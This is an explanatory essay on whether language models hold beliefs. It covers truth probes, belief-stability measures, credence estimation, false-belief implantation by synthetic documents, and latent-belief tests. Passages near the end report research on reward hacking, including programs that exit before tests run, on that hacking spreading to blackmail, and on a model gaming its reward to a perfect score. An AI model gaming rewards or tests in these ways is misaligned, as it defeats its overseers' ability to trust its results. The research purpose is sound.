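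Suppose a model produced only two activations for each statement, such as (3, 1) and (4, 2) for true statements and (1, 3) and (2, 4) for false ones. A probe could subtract the second number from the first and classify the statement as true if the result is positive. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but many probes work similarly, by finding one direction in which true and false statements differ.

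In McCarthy's terms, a probe is a candidate belief predicate, and as with the thermostat, we need to know whether it is a good one. High accuracy isn't enough to show this. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand. Similarly, because researchers can label only fairly uncontroversial statements, a probe might learn to detect "true and widely believed" or "true and easy to check online" rather than just "true". Nobody would notice the difference until they used the probe on a disputed question, where it would be most useful.

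A probe that detects truth may still not detect belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. These forecasts are based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that the model doesn't believe or use.

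### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. The probes did well even on a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's language model LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

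At the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann tried, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When they trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

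Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway", and trains a probe to give the two sentences numbers that are far apart and add up to about 1. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned to do this almost perfectly, but they were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and the lowest possible score under this method is 50. A probe at the last layer had mostly learned to detect the word "not". It gave positive sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true.

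Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations of truth across a wider range of sentences. In their results, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, the direction that separated true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. This is some evidence that the models had no single way of representing truth. Researchers now also train probes on positive and negated sentences together, which should help with negation, but the probes could still be detecting some other property that correlates with truth.

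### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief.

| Condition | A representation that passes | A representation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks "Oslo is in Norway" and most other well-known facts as true | It does no better than a coin toss on well-known facts |
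| Coherence | It marks "Oslo is in Norway" as true and "Oslo is not in Norway" as false | It marks both as true |
| Uniformity | A probe trained on cities can also read whether 75 is bigger than 50 | The probe works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | When researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain | The model gives the same advice as before |

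Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein apply the accuracy condition only to questions we would expect the model to get right, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. That person can also allow the speaker many mistakes, so Herrmann and Levinstein require reasonable accuracy rather than perfection.

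A coherent representation gives the same result when someone rewords a sentence, and it also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a probe gave very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven", we wouldn't know which to report as the model's belief. Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people don't have it either. People are coherent enough that talking about their beliefs is useful, and Herrmann and Levinstein apply the same standard to models.

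The most uniform model would mark truth in a single direction at a single layer, whatever the subject, while the least uniform would have no consistent direction even for sentences about one narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between. They want uniformity because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers nobody knows. A model that tracked truth piecemeal might still have beliefs in some sense.

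They also accept that a representation could look more uniform once researchers have better tools for finding it. This makes sense if uniformity is a guide to when it is helpful to speak of belief. Uniformity would be an odd condition for belief itself, because better tools could then make a model more of a believer without changing the model. McCarthy's appeal to usefulness raised the same difficulty with the thermostat.

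The condition of use excludes records like the one shown only on a display in the lobby. Researchers can test whether a representation meets the condition by altering the activations and watching what the model does. This is easy for grammar, because a model that treats "people" as singular should follow it with "is" instead of "are". Belief is harder to test, because what a model does with a belief also depends on what else it is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would give different answers. So the condition requires only that a model tends to use the representation as one would use a belief.

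Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for any condition and don't say how to weigh the conditions against each other. In their view, the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. McCarthy's seven conditions were loose in the same way. The failures of 2023 support using several conditions together, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes relied on accuracy alone and those of Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence.

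### The Lockean thesis and Leitgeb's condition

All four conditions concern a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also persist when the model receives new information, as people's beliefs mostly do. Philosophers have studied a related question about credences.

The Lockean thesis is that belief is credence above some threshold. Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter condition, that the credence must also stay above the threshold when we suppose any other claim that the believer doesn't disbelieve.

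For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75 and Maria thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that today is a public holiday. She thinks a restaurant is 60 per cent likely to be open on a holiday and 98 per cent likely otherwise. Her credence that it is open is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.87, which is enough for belief on the Lockean thesis. But her credence that today is not a holiday is only 0.7, so she doesn't disbelieve that it is one. If she supposes that it is a holiday, her credence that the restaurant is open falls to 0.6, which is below the threshold. By Leitgeb's condition, she therefore doesn't believe that the restaurant is open.

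Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a belief that fails under one supposition is treated the same as a belief that fails under a thousand. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn the condition into a matter of degree and apply it to language models. They imagine a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would be more fragile than its belief about Paris, even though testing each claim by itself would show no difference.

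### Graded belief stability

Dies and colleagues use a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They train it partly on statements about real places, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". For "neither", they use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", because a model should have no opinion about places that don't exist. For each statement, the probe gives three probabilities that add up to 1. They say the model believes the statement if "true" has the highest probability, disbelieves it if "false" does, and suspends belief if "neither" does.

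They then set the threshold t at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. The threshold can be low, because with three options the highest probability may be just over a third. In their experiments, the threshold ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. We wouldn't normally say that a person believes something if their credence in it is 0.36. The threshold also depends entirely on the model's weakest belief, so a single borderline statement can move it.

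A second probe reads sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a belief and x is another claim that the model doesn't disbelieve. Its probability of "true" serves as an estimate of Pr(P | x), the probability of P supposing x. The graded belief stability of P, written γ(P), is the share of these other claims under which P stays above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of claims x with Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of claims x)

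Suppose that we test a model on just five claims and get these results.

| Claim | True | False | Neither | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | belief |
| Paris is in France | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | belief |
| Surat is in India | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | belief |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | suspended |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | disbelief |

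The weakest belief is the one about Surat, so the threshold is 0.60. We leave out the claim about Palembang because the model disbelieves it, which leaves three other claims to suppose for each belief.

Suppose the model's support for "Oslo is in Norway" is 0.91 given the claim about Paris, 0.88 given the claim about Surat, and 0.35 given that Oslo is in Sweden. Two of the three values are above the threshold of 0.60, so the claim's stability is 2/3. If the values for "Paris is in France" are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.89, its stability is 1, even though the model initially supported both claims equally. If the values for "Surat is in India" are 0.58, 0.57 and 0.49, its stability is 0. The threshold is the model's initial support for this claim, so any loss of support puts it below.

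### What Dies and colleagues found

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had released the models between February 2024 and March 2025. The statements covered the locations of cities, what drugs treat, and what words mean. Some were negated, and no city, drug or word appeared in both the training and test sets. For cities, each model had more than 600 beliefs and about 1,200 claims that it didn't disbelieve, which made over 700,000 pairs for the second probe.

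| | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (each model's mean, then the median across models) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of the variation in stability that probability predicts (median) | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Distance from coherence (median) | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. The probability a model gave to a claim predicted, by itself, less than half of the variation in the claim's stability. The remaining variation was not all noise, because the same claims tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across models. After Dies and colleagues allowed for probability, stability was positively correlated in 99 per cent of model pairs,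 though the correlation was typically only about 0.2 to 0.3. They point out that they tested all the models with the same statements and the same kind of probe, so the agreement might come partly from the wording or the measurement.

Coherence here means that the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could come from one consistent set of probabilities. One of the rules is that "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be false than P is by itself. This rule comes from the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues use, and ordinary conditional probabilities don't have to obey it. In the toy example, "Oslo is in Norway" has a 0.03 probability of being false, so "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" would break the rule if it had a 0.50 probability of being false. For any model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs satisfied all the rules exactly, but the violations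 were usually modest. A distance of 0.015 means that the nine probabilities for a pair need to change by about 1.5 percentage points each to become coherent.

To see whether stability was related to behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged it three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" After each challenge they measured how much the probability of the model's first answer had changed since the previous measurement. If it went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85, then to 0.75, the average change would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 3, or about 0.08.

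The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. It included zero in the other 24. The measure also counts a model becoming more confident in its answer as movement, so it doesn't show that less stable beliefs were more likely to collapse.

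### What the stability score leaves out

Dies and colleagues say that the exact scores shouldn't be taken out of context, because they depend on the method. When they estimated Pr(P | x) another way, the ranking of beliefs was similar but the scores clustered near 1. One of the two other probes they tried gave weaker and less consistent results. Their invented names also cover only one reason for suspending belief, never having heard of something. A model might also suspend belief because the evidence is mixed.

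They also warn against trying to make models as stable as possible. A model that kept answering that Oslo was in Sweden, whatever anyone told it, would have a very stable but false belief. Stability also doesn't show whether a model uses a belief in other tasks, which is part of what researchers call belief depth.

Another problem is that the measure gives all of its roughly 1,200 claims x the same weight. Supposing "Oslo is in Sweden" could therefore lower the stability of "Oslo is in Norway" by less than 0.001, even though this kind of conflict motivated the measure. Most of the other claims are about unrelated cities, and a sensible person who supposes that Paris is in France doesn't become less sure that Surat is in India. So a low score may show that unrelated text easily disturbs the probe's reading, and not that the model's beliefs conflict. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that weighting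 the claims differently would define different kinds of stability. Giving more weight to relevant claims would bring the score closer to their own example.

### Whether these numbers are credences

The stability criterion assumes that we can measure how strongly a model supports a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three current methods and doubt that they can do this. They think models may well have credences, or degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Even if the credences exist, they argue, the usual measurements of them might be wrong.

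The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is that Oslo is in Norway. But a chatbot picks the tokens in its answer at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. Its answer might be 95 per cent this time and 80 per cent the next, so a single report is unreliable.

Researchers can instead ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. If the model says "Norway" 95 times, they infer a credence of about 0.95. The trouble is that the result depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. Before the lottery, the model gives each token k a score xₖ, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

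pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) ÷ the sum of e^(xᵢ/T) over all tokens i

If "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has a score of 0, and no other answer is possible, then "Yes" has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5, and 0.73 at 2. The model is the same in each case, so these can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from the model's training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches a credence.

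The third method is to read the probabilities of the tokens directly. Suppose someone asks "Is Oslo in Norway?" and the model gives "Yes" 0.70, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.03. "Sure" means the same as "Yes", so a credence of 0.75 seems better than 0.70. We could also ignore the irrelevant words and divide by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No", which gives 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or 0.88. This leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to include it. The probabilities may also change if we ask "Is it true that Oslo is in Norway?" instead.

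Keeling and Street treat probes separately, as evidence about whether models have credences at all. If a probe can predict truth, the model contains information about truth, but that information needn't be a belief. In principle, a probe could succeed by reading the model's desires, if the model happened to desire true things more strongly. Even a belief-like representation might just mark claims as true or false, without any degree of confidence. A probe's probabilities don't show whether the model has any, because the probe is trained to match the correct labels, not the model's confidence. Dies and colleagues accept that their probabilities may not be the model's credences, and call them estimates of support.

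Their experiment helps answer the question because it connects a measurement inside the model with separate behaviour. However, they measured that behaviour by dividing the probability of each of two permitted answers by their total, which is much like the calculation that gave 0.88. This is a fine measure of how much an answer shifts, but it can't show that either number is a credence.

A stronger test would combine Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use with degrees of belief. Researchers could push the representation of "Oslo is in Norway" a quarter of the way towards false, then halfway, and check whether the model's answers, travel advice and choices between bets all shifted by matching amounts. If one number predicted all of these changes, it would function as a credence. Researchers who study latent belief, a single number inferred from a model's answers, likewise check whether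 it predicts the model's other answers and decisions.

The model might fail this test and still believe that Oslo is in Norway. Under McCarthy's rule, a machine has a belief if it has that belief under every reasonably good predicate. Methods that give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.88 disagree about how confident the model is, but all of them give "yes" a much higher value than "no". For a well-known fact, that agreement may be enough for a yes-or-no belief, even if the model has no exact credence. The rule would help much less with a claim that some methods put at 0.45 and others at 0.60.

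## A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F

Most cakes bake at about 350 °F (177 °C), and a language model will usually give that temperature because it was trained on thousands of recipes. This answer doesn't show whether the model believes the claim or only repeats it. Researchers can test this better by training a model on documents that falsely give the temperature as 450 °F (232 °C), because they then know where the claim came from and can work out what else should change if the model believes it. A model that only repeats the claim will answer "450" when asked for the temperature, but one that believes it should also set the oven to 450 °F when writing code to control it, and keep giving that number when someone objects.

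Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a set of tests in *Believe It or Not*. The tests measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three dimensions: generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model still treats the fact as true after scrutiny and argument. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for claims it already treated as true.

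### Three ways to plant a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims, which they sorted into four classes by how hard each should be to implant.

| Class | Example | What the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training data end earlier |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
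| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that counts against the claim |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics that contradicts it |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A false claim alone leaves too much unspecified. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

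Slocum and colleagues then compared three methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was to put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second method, direct editing, changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on invented news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all support the claim. The researchers used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

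### Oven code, kitchen safety and a repair budget

To test generality, the researchers gave the cake model jobs such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about safety rules about temperature in commercial bakeries, without mentioning how hot a cake oven should be, and asked for rough estimates, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Hotter ovens wear out at a different rate, so the false temperature should affect the estimate through several steps of reasoning.

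A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth better. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the belief rates describe only responses that clearly fitted one or the other. This matters most for recent events, because the original model declined to answer open questions about them about half the time, and the trained model still declined about a fifth of the time.

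| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | Mostly uses the claim, though less in tasks about egregious ones | Mostly fails to use it | Mostly uses the claim, though less in tasks about egregious ones |
| Instruction to doubt its training | Belief falls substantially | Fails | Belief falls slightly, but is weaker for egregious claims |
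| Criticising a text that makes the claim | Often rejects the claim | Fails | Usually misses the error, except in egregious claims |
| Debate with another model | Often gives way | Fails | Mostly holds, but is weaker for egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Reads most claims as true, except egregious ones | Poor | Reads most claims as true, except egregious ones |
| Probe trained to find planted falsehoods | Finds them | Finds them | Misses all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones |

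The first row shows why generality isn't enough to establish belief. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked what a finance degree should teach, the document-trained model recommended psychology and neuroscience and cited the invented research. The prompted model gave almost the same answer, so a model can apply a claim widely while only following instructions for the length of a conversation.

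Testing for generality still detects a cruder kind of repetition. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how much they differed from one another. When all the documents paraphrased the same description, the model did well on direct questions about the claim, but much worse when it had to use the claim in a task or work out its consequences.

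### Telling the model that it is wrong

Prompted models were much less likely than document-trained models to maintain a planted claim when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters defeated an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model said the amendment had been defeated, while the document-trained model said it had passed and repeated the invented margin.

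The document-trained model also kept this belief when the researchers showed it a false account of the vote, said that another model had written it, and asked what was wrong with the account. It raised a muddled objection about an abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed. In the debate, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions in the story, and the trained model explained them away with details from the invented world.

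Reasoning before answering made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, it noted that 350 °F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. This may reflect how the model reasons as much as what it believes, since its training may never have rewarded it for questioning what it already accepted.

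A planted belief's robustness should also be compared with that of ordinary beliefs. Document-trained models often gave up the planted claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model, which had no planted falsehood, was about as easily swayed by search results that supported the falsehood. A planted belief that gives way to a convincing source may therefore be no shallower than a genuine one. A belief that no source could shift would be more robust, but no more like a model's ordinary beliefs.

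### What the probes add

The ordinary probes learned to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. The researchers then checked whether a probe would mark "450 °F" as true and "350 °F" as false. It made both mistakes for most of the planted claims, whether they were planted by prompts or documents. So the prompted models passed this test too, even though they often abandoned the same claims under pressure. Such a probe may detect what a model is going along with at the moment.

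A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They also included 20 facts they had not planted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60, and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting what the model had learned recently. It found most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those planted by documents.

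Even when the probe classifies a planted claim as false, the model may still believe it. The invented documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seemed to rely partly on whether a claim sounded normal. People can be surprised that a day on Venus is longer than its year and still believe it. The probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios. If the model treated the planted claim as a story, that would be a better reason to doubt that it believed the claim.

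### Whether the model is only pretending

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model with a planted belief could still be playing a role, and that checking whether the planting worked is much the same problem as finding out what any other model believes. Researchers who know where a claim came from know what to look for, but they still need a criterion for belief.

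Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against the role-playing explanation. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did well on direct questions but badly when asked to examine its reasoning. When they set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model dropped subtle claims and false recent events much more often than the document-trained model did. If the document-trained model was playing a role, it kept doing so when there was good reason to stop.

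How the model learns the claim seems to matter more than whether the documents look genuine. In one experiment, every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, but they came to believe all except the egregious claims about as strongly as they did without it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true. When they removed those instructions, the belief was gone, apparently because the model had learned to pretend without learning anything about cakes or gravity.

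Planted beliefs can still differ from ordinary ones in ways that the three dimensions don't cover. Document-trained models sometimes bring up the planted subject when it is barely relevant, and often reveal the planted belief when someone asks whether they have surprising beliefs. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. A person who believed that cakes bake at 450 °F would have no particular reason to mention it in a conversation about careers.

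### The inverse-cube law

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the force falls with the cube of the distance, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, so that doubling the distance would cut it to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the false law, it correctly described the law as false.

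A likely explanation is that the model still has its original knowledge of physics and uses it when looking for errors but not when solving a problem. The wording of the request, which implies that the text contains an error, is a less likely explanation, because the same request didn't make the Kansas model reject its planted claim. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted well how successful the planting was, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests. This fits the idea that new training competes with old knowledge without erasing it.

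A yes-or-no criterion has to favour one of these results. The model believes the inverse-cube law if believing a law means using it to solve problems, but not if it means maintaining the law under criticism. Under McCarthy's rule, a machine believes only what it believes on every reasonably good predicate, so if both tests supply reasonable predicates, the model would believe neither law. This cautious answer would be a poor guide for a student about to ask the model for homework help.

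Averaging everything into a single score avoids the choice but hides the split. Suppose we use invented percentages to compare the gravity model with a model that answers inconsistently everywhere.

| | Gravity model | Wavering model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the false law in physics problems | 90% | 50% |
| Accepts the false law when criticising a text | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Both models score 50 per cent, but we should use them differently. The gravity model would be a terrible physics tutor but quite a good proofreader of physics textbooks, while the wavering model would be unreliable at both jobs. Changing the weights used in the score wouldn't fix this, since under any weights another model with a different pattern could get the same score.

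A full profile would report the two results separately. Slocum and colleagues mostly report their tests this way, and Schwitzgebel would describe Juliet the same way, since her professed belief in racial equality shows up in some settings but not others. But researchers can always add another test to a profile. Slocum and colleagues also tried a test in Korean, a test with distracting questions, and a test in which the model thinks it wrote the text itself; the last made a moderate difference in some cases. For the Kansas claim, which the model kept through both criticism and debate, shortening the profile to "it believes this" would lose little. For the gravity claim, the shortest accurate report is probably that the model calculates with the false law but rejects it when looking for mistakes.

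### One model that accepts any fact in its prompt

Training a separate model for every falsehood is slow, and researchers often want to study many falsehoods. For instance, they might want to see how a model behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a single model that would believe whatever they put in a special "facts" tag in its system prompt.

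The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims on subjects from astronomy to video games, along with documents that treated each claim as true. Each training example had a claim in the tag, followed by a document about it, and the model learned to predict only the document. This taught it to write as if any claim in the tag were true. They also included true claims so that the model wouldn't associate the tag with falsehood. Other examples were ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

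They then tested the model on claims it had never seen in training. If the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, for example, they could ask the model how old Apple was. The model counted as believing the claim only if it used it without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. A person who says "according to my instructions, Apple is 28 years old" is reporting the claim rather than asserting it.

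On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 added about 0.1. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

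The beliefs were weaker under push-back. The researchers asked the model whether a claim was accurate, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then said that they had checked and it should correct itself. In one run, the model maintained the claim to the end in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original model. Models trained on a single claim each maintained it even more often. The new method therefore falls between prompting and ordinary document training, which is hard to express if belief must be either present or absent.

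A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 per cent of the claims. In at most 20 per cent of cases, it did so without citing the prompt. Most of what looked like belief was open compliance with the tag, which is a reason not to read too much into the headline rate.

The new method had one clear advantage over training a model on each claim, which was that it did less harm to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The original model gave an average probability of 0.01 to the existence of invented things like the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". After ordinary document training, models gave them 0.34, while Sutradhar and Roger's model gave them 0.12. Implanting one false belief in the usual way seems to have made models more credulous about other things.

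### When the measure becomes the target

To stop the model from citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the claim and never named the tag or the system prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The model then matched single-claim training on some tests, and it kept to its claims when challenged in 55 per cent of conversations instead of 47.

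But the reward was almost the same as the researchers' definition of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before. After the training, a higher belief rate is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it was before.

Some of their failed attempts show how this can happen. An early version of the reward gave credit for responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then acted on the claims 95 per cent of the time, but it still cited the prompt in 78 to 93 per cent of those responses to direct questions. In another run, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. This was a perfect score on the researchers' own measure, but the model had mostly just stopped writing the kind of reasoning that could have lowered it.

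They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a middle layer are steering the model towards. For each token, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words after reading a false claim in the tag and 0.01 after a true one. The specially trained model, before reinforcement learning, averaged 0.01 in both cases. The lens results are better evidence than the belief rate that the model wasn't privately rejecting the claims, because neither stage of training used the lens.

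This evidence isn't conclusive, however, because the count also fell when false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Training may have made the models accept more of what they read, or it may have weakened this sign of doubt. The lens remained somewhat informative after reinforcement learning. Claims that produced more words for falsehood were less likely to survive push-back, with a correlation of −0.37. Before that stage there was almost no correlation.

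Slocum and colleagues didn't train their models on their tests, but they tried several versions of each method and reported the ones that worked best. Choosing versions this way creates the same kind of pressure as training on the tests, though much weaker. The best safeguard is probably to use a test that played no part in developing the method.

### A belief that later training ignores

Jose and Stastny provide such a test in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They studied reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task, such as by writing a program that exits before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmail. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model in its prompt that reward hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this spread. One might expect a model that already believed reward hacking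 was acceptable during training not to need the prompt.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then did well on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably, applied this view to related questions, defended it in debate, and approved more of its own hacks. But when Jose and Stastny trained it to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models. Using a prompt instead of the documents largely prevented the problem.

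Documents could influence later training when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it used this kind of moral reasoning more often. The original model had no strong link between hacking and this view of ethics, but it probably had one between hacking and bad behaviour in general. As with gravity, it seems easier to teach a model something new than to displace what it has already learned.

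Jose and Stastny conclude that the implanted belief may have been shallow. Their experiment used one model and one training environment, and the belief was about what is acceptable, whereas the beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' work were about facts. The result can also be described without calling the belief shallow. A person can sincerely believe that there is nothing wrong with skipping a family dinner, and still feel guilty and behave worse all evening after skipping one. We would usually say that they did believe it, but that an old association still affected them. Whether a model's response to later training counts towards what it believes depends on how much of its behaviour we expect a belief to control.

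## A model deciding whom to test for kidney disease

We can test how much of a model's behaviour a belief controls by asking the model a single question, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, in many different ways. If the model has a degree of belief about whether the patient is ill, that should explain its estimate of his risk, its advice on whether to test him, and whether it would bet on his being ill. On interpretive accounts, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough.

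In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn this idea into a test. They use some of a model's answers to estimate one number for each patient, then check how well that number predicts the model's other answers. The number is a latent belief, meaning that nobody observes it directly.

### One number for each patient

One of the patients is a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and reports no diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Suppose a model's latent belief that he has chronic kidney disease, z, is 0.30. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of z. If the model states a probability several times, its answers should scatter around 0.30. If it makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test him, they use this rule for the chance that it says yes:

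logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln(z ÷ (1 − z)). It is 0 when z is 0.5, negative when z is lower and positive when z is higher. Each decision has its own α, which reflects how likely the model is to answer yes to that prompt in general, and its own β, which reflects how sharply the answer depends on z. Smolin and Wilder estimate both from other patients.

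Some prompts tell the model when to act, for example by saying that it should test the patient if his probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. For these, Smolin and Wilder also use a version of the rule with the instructed threshold t built in:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(t))

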